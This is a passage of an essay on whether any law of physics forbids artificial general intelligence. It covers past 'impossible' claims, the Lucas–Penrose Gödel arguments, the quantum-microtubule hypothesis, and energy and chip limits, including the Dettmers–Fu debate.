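Eric Betzig separated molecules in time instead. If a blurred spot comes from a single molecule, its centre can be located with an error of Abbe's limit divided by √N, where N is the number of photons collected, so 100 photons reduce the error to a tenth of the limit. This works only if the molecules are far apart, but tracing a fine structure requires molecules that are close together. In 2005 Betzig heard of fluorescent proteins that light can switch on. He and Harald Hess built a microscope in Hess's living room that switched on a few molecules at a time, located them, bleached them and moved on to the next few. Their first published images resolved details of about 10 nanometres. Hell, Betzig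 and W. E. Moerner, whose laboratory had detected single molecules in a crystal in 1989, shared the Nobel Prize in 2014. Abbe had expected that getting past his limit would take a different kind of instrument, but these microscopes use ordinary lenses and visible light.

Theorems about flat crystals misled people in a similar way. In the 1930s, Rudolf Peierls and Lev Landau argued that a crystal one atom thick could not exist, because heat would shake its atoms too far from their places. David Mermin proved this rigorously in 1968. In 2004, Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and their colleagues isolated graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, by peeling graphite with adhesive tape.

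The proof covers a sheet that is infinitely wide and confined to a plane. The atoms' displacements grow without limit as the sheet gets wider, but only with the logarithm of its width. With graphene's stiffness, the typical displacement at room temperature is about 6 per cent of the distance between neighbouring atoms in a sheet a hundredth of a millimetre wide, and about 8 per cent in a sheet a metre wide. A real sheet can also ripple out of the plane, which helps stabilise it. The theorem is still true, but does not apply to any sheet people can make.

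Textbook accounts of refraction left out a possibility by assuming that a material's refractive index, n, was always positive. By Snell's law, light that enters a material from air at an angle θ to the perpendicular bends to an angle whose sine is sin θ/n, so with a positive n the beam always continues on the far side of the perpendicular. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Victor Veselago calculated that n would be negative in a material whose electric and magnetic responses were both negative, and that the beam would then turn back to the side it came from. For n = −1.5, a beam arriving at 45° would leave the surface at about −28°, compared with about +28° in glass. No known natural material had both negative responses.

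In 2001 Richard Shelby, David Smith and Sheldon Schultz sent microwaves through a prism built from copper strips and rings, and measured a refractive index of −2.7. Prospect reports that other groups later bent red and green laser light with similar materials. Some physicists objected that part of the wave would have to travel faster than light, but no signal does. Only the crests behave unusually, running backwards while the energy goes forwards.

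### A mechanism nobody had found

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people might learn the distances, sizes and motions of the stars but never their chemical composition. He assumed that chemists could not analyse a substance without a sample. Joseph Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, without knowing their cause. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element absorbs and emits its own set of colours, and Kirchhoff identified sodium in the Sun. William Huggins soon identified elements in other stars.

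Comte based his claim on the lack of any known method, not on a physical law. A forecaster in 1835 could have noticed this, but could not have known that the dark lines in spectra would supply a method.

### Has anyone achieved a goal that a basic law excludes?

Nobody has achieved a goal that energy conservation or the light-speed limit excludes, and apparent exceptions, such as the OPERA neutrino measurement, turned out to be errors. Physicists came closest to abandoning energy conservation around 1930 because of beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron and becomes the next element in the periodic table.

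The nuclei before and after the decay have definite energies, so every electron from the same substance should carry off the same amount. Instead, the electrons had every energy from almost zero up to a maximum. One explanation was that they all started with the maximum and lost some of it on the way out. Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this in 1927 by enclosing a radioactive form of bismuth in a calorimeter, a device that measures heat, thick enough to stop the electrons. If the lost energy had stayed inside, they would have found about 1.05 million electronvolts per decay. They found about 0.35 million, which was the average energy of the electrons, so the calorimeter had not captured the missing energy.

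Niels Bohr suggested in 1930 that energy might not be conserved in beta decay. He had made a similar proposal about light and electrons in 1924, and experiments had refuted it within a year. In December 1930, Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an undetected neutral particle, now called the neutrino, carried off the missing energy.

If energy were conserved only on average, as Bohr proposed, an occasional electron could carry more than the energy difference between the two nuclei. If Pauli's particle existed, the electrons' energies would have a sharp maximum equal to that difference, and the measurements agreed with this. Bohr gave up his proposal in 1936. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor.

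Until the particle Pauli proposed was detected, a sceptic could have dismissed it by saying that physicists will always invent a particle to protect a favourite law.

Other conservation laws have turned out to be wrong. Chemists treated mass as conserved, but when a reactor splits uranium, about a thousandth of the uranium's mass becomes energy. Physicists also believed that parity is conserved, meaning that nature does not distinguish left from right. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang noticed that nobody had tested this in beta decay, and Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then found that cobalt-60 nuclei emit more electrons in one direction along their axis of spin than in the other. This made it possible in principle to explain left and right to a distant correspondent by message alone, which would be impossible if parity were always conserved. A conservation law is therefore only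 as reliable as its tests in the circumstances that matter. Energy conservation has passed such tests in every process that a machine might use.

### Clarke's first law

The writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a general lesson from cases like Newcomb's. His first law is that when a "distinguished but elderly scientist" calls something possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he calls something impossible, he is "very probably wrong".

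| Scientist | Year and age | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comte | 1835, 37 | Impossible to learn what stars are made of | Wrong |
| Newcomb | 1903, 68 | Impossible to fly far with known materials and forces | Wrong |
| Einstein | 1907, 28 | Impossible to signal faster than light | Right so far |
| Bohr | 1930, 44 | Possible that energy conservation fails in beta decay | Wrong |
| Rutherford | 1933, 62 | Commercial atomic power unlikely ever to come | Wrong |
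| Landau | 1937, 29 | Impossible for a flat crystal to exist | Right only for an infinite sheet |

Newcomb and Rutherford fit the law well. Bohr contradicts its first half, and the Paris Academy contradicts its second, since it was right to dismiss perpetual motion. Age is a worse predictor than whether the scientist could name a physical law that forbade the goal itself. Einstein could, given his premise about cause and effect, but Comte and Rutherford could not.

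Famous mistakes are also a biased sample. People retell the story of Newcomb and the aeroplane because he was wrong. In the same article he ridiculed an expedition, funded by Congress, that had tried to bring rain to Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky. He was right about that, but hardly anybody remembers it. Nobody has counted how often scientists have called something impossible, so their error rate is unknown. Ten famous errors would be a failure rate of 50 per cent if they had made twenty such claims, and 1 per cent if they had made a thousand.

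## Does any law of physics forbid artificial general intelligence?

No known law of physics forbids artificial general intelligence (AGI), and human brains are good evidence that physicists won't find one. It is harder to say whether a law could stop computers in particular from achieving it. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that computers cannot match human understanding because of physics nobody has yet discovered.

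### The argument from brains

The argument that AGI is physically possible has four steps.

1. The human brain is a physical object, and everything it does obeys the laws of physics.
2. People do the full range of human intellectual work with their brains.
3. The laws of physics allow whatever happens in nature.
4. Therefore the laws of physics allow a physical object to do the full range of human intellectual work.

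To get from there to AGI, we also have to assume that the laws treat a built object the same way as one that grew. No known law refers to an object's history. Many chemists once believed that only living things could produce organic compounds, but in 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea from an inorganic salt, and it was the same substance as the urea in urine. The no-cloning theorem prevents anyone from copying a particular brain's exact quantum state, but general intelligence can't depend on one exact state, because eight billion people have it and no two of their brains are alike.

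Physical law therefore does not rule out AGI. But the argument does not establish whether a digital computer can be generally intelligent. It also does not establish whether or when people could build a generally intelligent machine, just as the Sun's existence does not settle those questions for fusion power. Nor do brains show that a machine more intelligent than any human is possible.

Dualists, who believe that the mind is not physical, reject the first step. If a non-physical mind steered the body, some atoms in the brain would move in ways that physical forces could not explain, and nobody has observed this. Around 1900 the American chemist Wilbur Atwater kept volunteers in a sealed calorimeter for days at a time, and the energy they gave off matched the energy from their food to well within 1 per cent. His experiments support energy conservation in people, but they could not have detected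 a very small non-physical effect on a few neurons.

Other dualists think the brain causes everything people do and conscious experience is something extra. They have no reason to think AGI impossible, because AGI is defined by the work a system can do, not by what it feels. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, separates what it takes to simulate the brain's physical action from what produces awareness and what explains it. Someone can hold that a simulated brain would feel nothing and still expect it to prove theorems and write contracts as well as a person. Penrose's position is more radical, since he thinks no computer can properly simulate the brain's physical action.

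### Universal computation

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a finite table of rules. He showed that one such machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can do the work of any other if the other machine's rules are written on its tape. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory, which is why the same laptop can play chess and calculate taxes. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed that a universal Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure.

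Their proposal concerns procedures and does not directly cover physical objects such as brains. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) turned it into a claim about physics, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. In his version, the universal computer can simulate every finite physical system "perfectly" and "by finite means". "Perfectly" means that no experiment's results could distinguish the simulation from the original. "By finite means" means that each step of the computation involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that somebody could write down in full.

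Turing's machine fails this test in classical physics, where a quantity such as position can take a continuous range of values that a machine working with separate symbols can only approximate. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that avoids the problem, and showed that known quantum theory is compatible with the principle. His machine can do some tasks much faster than any Turing machine, but a Turing machine could eventually compute every function of whole numbers that his machine can.

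To simulate 50 quantum particles with two states each, a conventional computer may have to store 2⁵⁰ numbers, about 10¹⁵. For 300 particles it would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the brain relied on quantum effects of this kind, an ordinary computer might be able to simulate it in principle but never in practice. If the brain is effectively classical, this problem does not arise. The simulation would still be approximate, but neurons already work amid the constant jostling of warm water, so errors much smaller than that jostling should not affect how well the simulated brain thinks.

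If the principle is true, AGI is possible on a computer, because the brain is a finite physical system and a universal computer could simulate it. Deutsch drew this conclusion in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He wrote that AGI "must be possible", given enough time and memory, and that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. He also claimed that the field had made no progress in six decades, so even someone who accepts the principle can't use it to predict when AGI will be built.

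Deutsch was more cautious in his 1985 paper, where he calls the principle an empirical claim, like energy conservation or the third law of thermodynamics. He sees no logical reason why nature should respect the limits of algorithms. He imagines a physical theory that predicts a device able to solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program will eventually stop. No computer program can do this. Physicists could test the theory by running programs on an ordinary computer. If a program stopped after the device had indicated that it would run forever, the theory would be wrong. If the theory survived every serious test, physicists would have to give up the principle.

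No theory like that has succeeded, which is the main evidence for the principle. The principle remains a conjecture because physicists have no complete theory of quantum gravity to check it against. Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a brain, but their objection concerns what people can know, not a law of physics.

A failure of the principle would keep computers from general intelligence only if some process in nature were impossible to compute, the brain used that process, and human intellectual work depended on it. Penrose claims that all three are true.

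### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The argument that people can do something no computer can do begins with a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a machine could check every proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, a true statement that the system cannot prove, called its Gödel sentence.

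The same idea is easier to follow with computer programs. Suppose a program A examines other programs, and stops only when it has concluded that the program it is examining would run forever if given its own text. If A were given its own text and stopped, it would have wrongly concluded that it runs forever on that input. So if A never makes a mistake, it runs forever on its own text and can never conclude that it does.

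The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue in 1961 that minds are not machines. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In terms of program A, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that A captures every method by which human mathematicians can establish that a program runs forever.
2. Those methods are sound, meaning that they never lead to a false conclusion, so A is sound.
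3. Since A is sound, it runs forever on its own text and cannot establish that it does.
4. A mathematician who follows this reasoning has established that A runs forever on its own text.
5. The mathematician has therefore done something that A cannot do, so A does not capture every human method after all.

Since this would apply to any program in place of A, Lucas and Penrose concluded that no program can match human mathematical understanding.

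The fourth step is flawed because the reasoning about A proves only that *if* A is sound, it runs forever on its own text. To conclude that A does run forever, the mathematician has to know that A is sound. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument, by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. He pointed out that a machine can prove the conditional statement too, so people have no advantage over the machine unless they can also establish that it is consistent.

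Checking consistency can be very difficult even for a simple system. One example is ordinary arithmetic with one added axiom, Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the enlarged system is consistent. If it is false, arithmetic can prove that some even number is a counterexample, so the system contradicts itself. The conjecture has been open since 1742, so nobody knows whether the system is consistent. A program that reproduced the reasoning of a human brain would be far more complicated.

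Penrose anticipated this objection and argued that if such a program consisted of axioms and rules, people would see that each axiom was true and each rule valid, because they could hardly rely on rules they doubted. Chalmers replies that a program equivalent to a brain need not resemble a list of axioms. It might be a vast network that takes in a statement and outputs yes or no. Logicians can convert such a network into axioms and rules, but a single rule might be about as complicated as the whole network, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it was valid.

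Even an expert can be wrong about simple axioms. The German logician Gottlob Frege built a foundation for arithmetic on a handful of principles that he considered logical truths. In 1902, when the second volume of this work was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the principles led to a contradiction.

People might instead learn which program they are by studying their brains. But Chalmers points out that this would bring in information from outside the program, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a system from learning about its own consistency from an outside source.

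*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) reports that Turing proposed another way out, which is to give up the hope that an intelligent machine would be consistent. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people often contradict themselves. Charlesworth explains in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) that, under the usual rules of logic, a system that proves both a statement and its opposite can prove anything, including that 0 equals 1, so it has no unprovable truths. He notes that Turing, Einstein and Gödel made mathematical errors in their research.

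The logician Hao Wang reported that Gödel was inclined to believe that the human mind surpasses any machine, but Gödel did not claim that his theorem alone proves it. In Charlesworth's paraphrase, Gödel claimed in 1951 that either no program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there is a particular truth of arithmetic that the human mind cannot master. The second possibility is not very surprising, and it allows for a machine that is as good at mathematics as people are. Gödel's claim also assumes that human reasoning is infallible, which Charlesworth argues is contradicted by psychological experiments.

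Chalmers prefers not to base his objection to Penrose's argument on human error. If the argument failed only because people make mistakes, their unreliability would let them do some arithmetic that no reliable machine could do, which he finds implausible. He is right that the argument fails even for a perfectly sound reasoner, as long as the reasoner cannot prove its own soundness.

### Penrose's second argument

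*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which most of its reviewers missed. The mathematician assumes for the sake of argument that a system F captures all her methods of proof, or "I am F" for short. Her methods are sound, so F must be sound, and she does not need to inspect F to check this. F′, the system formed by adding the assumption "I am F" to F, must also be sound. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But she has just reached that sentence using only her own methods and the assumption, which is all that F′ contains. This contradiction shows that she is not F.

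Chalmers considers this argument free of the obvious flaws of the earlier ones. He objects to the premise that the mathematician knows she is sound, because it leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is a machine. Consider the sentence G, "I do not believe G", and a reasoner who is certain that her beliefs are consistent. She reasons that if she believed G, she would notice that she believed it, and her beliefs would contradict one another. Since her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe G. But this means that G is true, so she now believes it. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it with certainty.

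Penrose (1996) replied that the paradox disappears if the reasoner judges only statements that a particular computation never stops. He imagines a being that asserts a statement of this kind if and only if it is true. The being can consistently believe in its own reliability, so self-trust need not lead to paradox. "I do not believe G" is not a statement of this kind. In the same paper, Penrose accepted several corrections to his logic from the Stanford logician Solomon Feferman, but argued that none affected the main argument.

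The reply answers the charge of paradox, but it does not show that human mathematicians resemble the imaginary being. The being is reliable by definition, but we can judge mathematicians only by their record. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map on a flat surface. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a gap. The four-colour theorem is equivalent to the statement that a program searching for a map that needs five colours never stops, so mathematicians can wrongly believe they have proved even this restricted kind of statement.

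Penrose explains that his argument is about an idealised mathematician. This makes it easier to defend but much less relevant to AGI, which only has to match real people. Real mathematicians will prove a finite number of theorems, and for any finite list of theorems there is a program that prints it. This doesn't help to find the program, but it means that an argument about what an ideal mathematician could prove in unlimited time cannot set a limit on a machine that does the work of real ones.

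According to *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021), mathematicians don't only derive theorems from fixed axioms. They also choose suitable assumptions, a fallible process that no precise calculus describes, and nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents a machine from doing the same. A program can adopt its own Gödel sentence as a new axiom. It then has a new Gödel sentence that it cannot prove, but so would a person who reasoned that way.

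*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians do not find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fully convincing, though they disagree about exactly what is wrong. That disagreement is some reason not to dismiss Penrose completely. But every version of the argument requires that people have a guarantee of their own reliability, and nobody has shown that they do.

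### Quantum collapse in the brain

If human understanding is not computable, the brain must use physics that is not computable. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, since Deutsch's quantum computer can simulate it. Penrose therefore looks for such physics where quantum theory meets gravity.

A quantum object can be in a superposition, which is a combination of two states, such as two positions. When somebody measures it, only one result appears, and physicists disagree about why. Penrose suggests that a superposition of two arrangements of mass is unstable because each arrangement curves space differently, so it collapses by itself, and sooner if the masses are larger. He also proposes that the outcome is not computable, but he has no equation for it.

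Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these collapses happen in microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. The tubes are made of proteins called tubulins, which can switch between slightly different shapes. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, many tubulins enter a superposition together, and its collapse affects how neurons fire. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński give an example in which a superposition of a billion tubulins, spread over about a thousand neurons, would collapse after half a second.

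Half a second is a long time for a superposition to last in warm, wet tissue. Passing ions and water molecules carry away information about an object's position, which destroys the superposition. This is called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly it would happen in a neuron. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a superposition of firing and not firing would put a million ions on both sides at once. Collisions would destroy the superposition of a single ion in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. The whole state would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, because a collision with any one of the million ions is enough to reveal whether the neuron has fired.

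For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the pattern of electric charge that travels along the tube. The electric force from the nearest ion would destroy a superposition of two kink positions in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Brain processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer, so he concluded that the brain is a classical system.

Hagan and his colleagues accept that superpositions of a firing neuron are unlikely, but say their theory uses neither these nor Tegmark's kinks. In their model, each tubulin is in a superposition of two shapes whose atomic nuclei are about one nuclear width apart, which is about ten million times smaller than the 24 nanometres Tegmark assumed. In his formula, decoherence time is inversely proportional to this distance, so the change alone lengthens the time to about 10⁻⁶ seconds. Other corrections, such as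 treating tubulin as an electric dipole, bring it to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

| Superposition | Estimated lifetime | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ s | Tegmark |
| Charge kink at two places in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ s | Tegmark |
| Tubulin in two shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s | Hagan and colleagues |
| Tubulin in two shapes, shielded by ordered water | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s | Hagan and colleagues |

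The corrected figure is still at least 5,000 times too short for the half-second example. To get closer, Hagan and his colleagues suppose that energy from the cell's metabolism keeps the nearby water ordered, and that a gel of another protein, actin, further shields the tubes. They did not measure either effect. The longer times also depend on the protein's atoms shifting by only the width of a nucleus. Such a shift hardly changes the protein's shape, so it is hard to see how it could affect a neuron.

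Hagan and his colleagues also criticised Tegmark's formula because it gives longer lifetimes at higher temperatures, even though heat normally destroys superpositions faster. But *Quantum Models of Mind* identifies a mistake in their treatment of the temperature regime. Another reply to Tegmark, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), defends a theory in which the mind acts on the brain through quantum effects that decoherence does not disturb. The theory therefore avoids his objection, but it does not rely on the brain acting as a quantum computer.

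Recent laboratory work has made quantum effects in microtubules more plausible but has not tested the main claim. In 2024 a team led from Howard University reported that microtubules fluoresce more efficiently under ultraviolet light than separate tubulins do, and attributed this to superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together. But such fluorescence lasts only a few billionths of a second. In the same year researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Penrose and Hameroff's theory predicts that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, but any theory in which microtubules do ordinary chemical or mechanical work in neurons could predict the same.

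Other physicists have tested the idea that gravity collapses quantum states. In 2020 a group reported a search at the Gran Sasso laboratory for the faint radiation that charged particles should emit in the simplest version of such a collapse, and found too little for that version to be true. Penrose does not think collapse has to produce radiation, so the result does not refute his own version.

Nobody has shown that a superposition in a living neuron lasts for even a thousandth of a second. Such a superposition would be a remarkable discovery, but it would support only part of Penrose's case. Experimenters would then have to show that the superposition collapses because of gravity, that no computer could calculate the outcome, and that people need such outcomes to think.

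### Building a machine if Penrose is right

If further experiments confirmed all of this, no digital computer could have full human understanding. An ordinary quantum computer couldn't either, since it computes the same functions. That would rule out computation as a route to AGI, just as chemistry is ruled out as a way to make gold from other elements.

If brains already use new physics, artificial general intelligence would remain an open goal. Deutsch noted in 1985 that if a physical system's behaviour depended on a function that no Turing machine can compute, people could in principle use that system to compute it. If microtubules in neurons behaved this way, engineers could try to build devices that exploited the same collapses, perhaps with microtubules grown for the purpose, and connect them to ordinary computers. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a review of *Shadows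 of the Mind*, McCarthy (1995) takes Penrose to claim that nobody can construct an artificial mind without new physics. Under that claim, builders would need to learn the new physics, but they could still use it to build an artificial mind.

If Penrose is right, no program on a digital computer will ever match human understanding in every respect. Someone might still build another kind of machine that does, but they would first need a theory of quantum gravity and then a way to control its effects inside a device. A forecast question would therefore need to specify whether it covers only digital computers or any machine.

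## Do the limits of energy and hardware put AGI out of reach?

Energy limits do not put AGI out of reach, because a human brain does the full range of intellectual work on about 20 watts, less than a laptop charger supplies. Chip limits are harder to judge. They could make AGI too expensive to build with current methods, even if other methods could still work.

### How much energy general intelligence needs

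Landauer's bound, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that spent all of its 20 watts on erasing bits could therefore erase at most

20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹

bits a second. This does not limit every kind of computation. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, an operation that loses no information, such as swapping 0 and 1, can in principle release no heat, and Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can use only such operations. But present chips lose information all the time, and neurons almost certainly do too.

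Matching the brain probably takes far less computing power than this ceiling. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the requirement. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (additions or multiplications per second) is enough to match the brain's abilities, and his estimate based on how neurons work ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. In the full report for Open Philanthropy, he judged it unlikely that the requirement exceeds the ceilings set by physical arguments like Landauer's, though he did not consider that method conclusive.

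Nvidia's Blackwell chip, common in AI data centres in 2026, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers and draws about 1,200 watts. That is 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 40 million times Landauer's bound for erasing a single bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, note that 4-bit precision is in line with estimates of the brain's precision.

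| Operations a second to match one brain | Blackwell chips at rated speed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low estimate) | 0.001 | 1.2 W |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) | 0.1 | 120 W |
| 10¹⁷ (high estimate) | 10 | 12 kW |
| 6.7 × 10²¹ (Landauer ceiling) | 670,000 | 800 MW |

Chips often run at less than a tenth of their rated speed. Even if Carlsmith's central figure required 20 times as much power, that would be 2.4 kilowatts, about what a kettle uses.

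The last row is a worst case, in which the brain wastes no energy and a computer needs one operation for each bit the brain erases. One artificial worker would then need the output of a large power station, which would put AGI out of practical reach. How much energy the brain wastes is disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Jacob Cannell replied that it comes close to the limit, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that Cannell's analysis is flawed. Yudkowsky's estimate would reduce the figure in the last row to about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, within Carlsmith's range.

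A computer as fast as a brain would still need the right program, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to find one. Human learning, at least, uses little energy. In its first 20 years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, a third of what an average American home uses in a year. That figure leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, and AI developers need some substitute for it.

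The ultimate physical limits on computing speed are much higher. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and Lloyd uses this to show that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram of matter, with E = mc² = 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In 1962, Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit of mc²/h, which gives 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann's interpretation of the uncertainty principle.

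*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* calculates that gravity lowers Lloyd's ceiling by a factor of a thousand for a computer that does many operations at once, and by a factor of a billion for one that does them in sequence. Even the lower of these two ceilings is more than 10¹⁹ times the brain's Landauer ceiling. Nobody will build Lloyd's computer, because it would have to use its entire mass as energy, but his ceiling doesn't prevent a computer from matching a brain.

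### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let AI models run on numbers stored in fewer bits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who expect AGI forget that computation is a physical process.

Dettmers begins with the movement of data. A computer has to bring numbers from memory to the circuits that combine them, and a larger memory is on average farther away. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a calculation with it takes about 0.15. Smaller transistors reduce the energy used by the calculation but do little to reduce the energy used by the wires, whose capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed in one or two decades. A chip with ten times as many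 arithmetic circuits would spend most of its time waiting for data. Designers can move less data by using each number many times once it has arrived, but Dettmers is right that data movement is now the main constraint on chips.

Second, he argues that AI chips have almost stopped improving. He thinks their performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that can be added only once, such as faster memory close to the processor and the moves from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit. Any further change, he says, will save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He expects improvements in how chips are connected in racks to run out too, in 2026 or 2027.

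The third step is that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose an AI model improves by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing. While chips were improving exponentially, they met most of the extra demand and costs stayed manageable. If chips and methods stood still, a developer with a one-gigawatt data centre would need ten gigawatts for the next improvement and a hundred for the one after, about a fifth of the electricity the United States generates. Dettmers concludes that "maybe one, maybe two more years" of scaling are left.

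This is a good argument that growth by sheer size must end soon. But it rules out AGI only if AGI is further away than the remaining steps can take us, and Dettmers does not estimate how far away it is.

He also compares computers with animals, whose food supply limits how many neurons they can have. He thinks human brains could not grow larger because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains. But food does not limit a computer's energy supply. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the largest AI data centre draws about 946 megawatts, roughly the power used by 47 million human brains.

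Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Dettmers says it should include physical work, and he doubts that robots will do most of it. Training data from the physical world is expensive, and many of the jobs still left to people, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, are hardly worth automating. Physical work is a harder goal than intellectual work, but people already do it with their hands, so no physical law rules out a robot that could do it, even if the robot would lose money.

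His earlier claims also depended on his definition of AGI. In forum comments from about 2020, posting as tim_dettmers, he called AGI physically impossible with classical computers because no silicon device could match a brain's computing density without overheating. He saw quantum computers as the only real hope. But he required AGI to avoid "silly" mistakes, and wrote that if it only had to solve problems better than people on average, he would roughly share a colleague's forecast instead. A limit on density matters less for a machine that can fill a building, though he argued that large clusters lose too much time passing data between chips.

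Dettmers's claims about chips concern only one route to AGI, training ever larger models of the present kind on chips that store numbers in one place and combine them in another. In a comment on his essay, a reader objected that it ignores memristors, components that can both store a number and multiply by it. Brower (2025), in *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen*, agreed with the objection and expects AGI to happen. Memristors are unproven at scale, but the principle works in brains, where synapses both store and process information.

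### Fu's reply and the evidence since

Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the cloud-computing company Together AI, replied within days in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that the best training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' capacity, and that models answering users often use less than 10 per cent. He added that the models of the time had been trained on older chips, so the effect of clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest chips had yet to be seen.

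Perfect use of the chips would make training at most five times faster, and no one will achieve that. Much of the unused capacity is circuits waiting for data, the problem Dettmers starts from. He and Fu disagree about how much of that capacity better software can recover. Fu's company sells computing and so has an interest in the answer, but the gains he describes are plausible. They are finite, so they would only delay reaching the limit Dettmers describes.

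NVIDIA says it can now train models with 4-bit numbers as accurately as with 8-bit or 16-bit ones, and much faster. Fu counts 4-bit training among the gains still to come, while Dettmers considers the move to 4-bit numbers the last gain of its kind.

Known physics leaves more room for improvement than Dettmers suggests. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional silicon could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of the chips of 2023. They aimed only to be right within a factor of ten, but their figure includes the energy lost in wires. The efficiency of AI chips had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. Engineers may not keep up that pace, but if they don't, the cause will be cost and difficulty, because the physical limit is still far off.

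Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, began shipping in August 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). Nvidia rates it at 3.5 times Blackwell's speed for 4-bit training, with memory that delivers data 2.8 times as fast. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that these chips will no longer improve meaningfully. But he made an exception for faster memory and better packaging, and Rubin is a larger chip that uses more power. His claim about 2018 also concerns performance per dollar, which depends on what customers pay.

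Training runs also have room to grow. A 946-megawatt site full of Blackwell chips, running at 30 per cent of their rated speed for 16-bit numbers, could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is about 150 times the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023.

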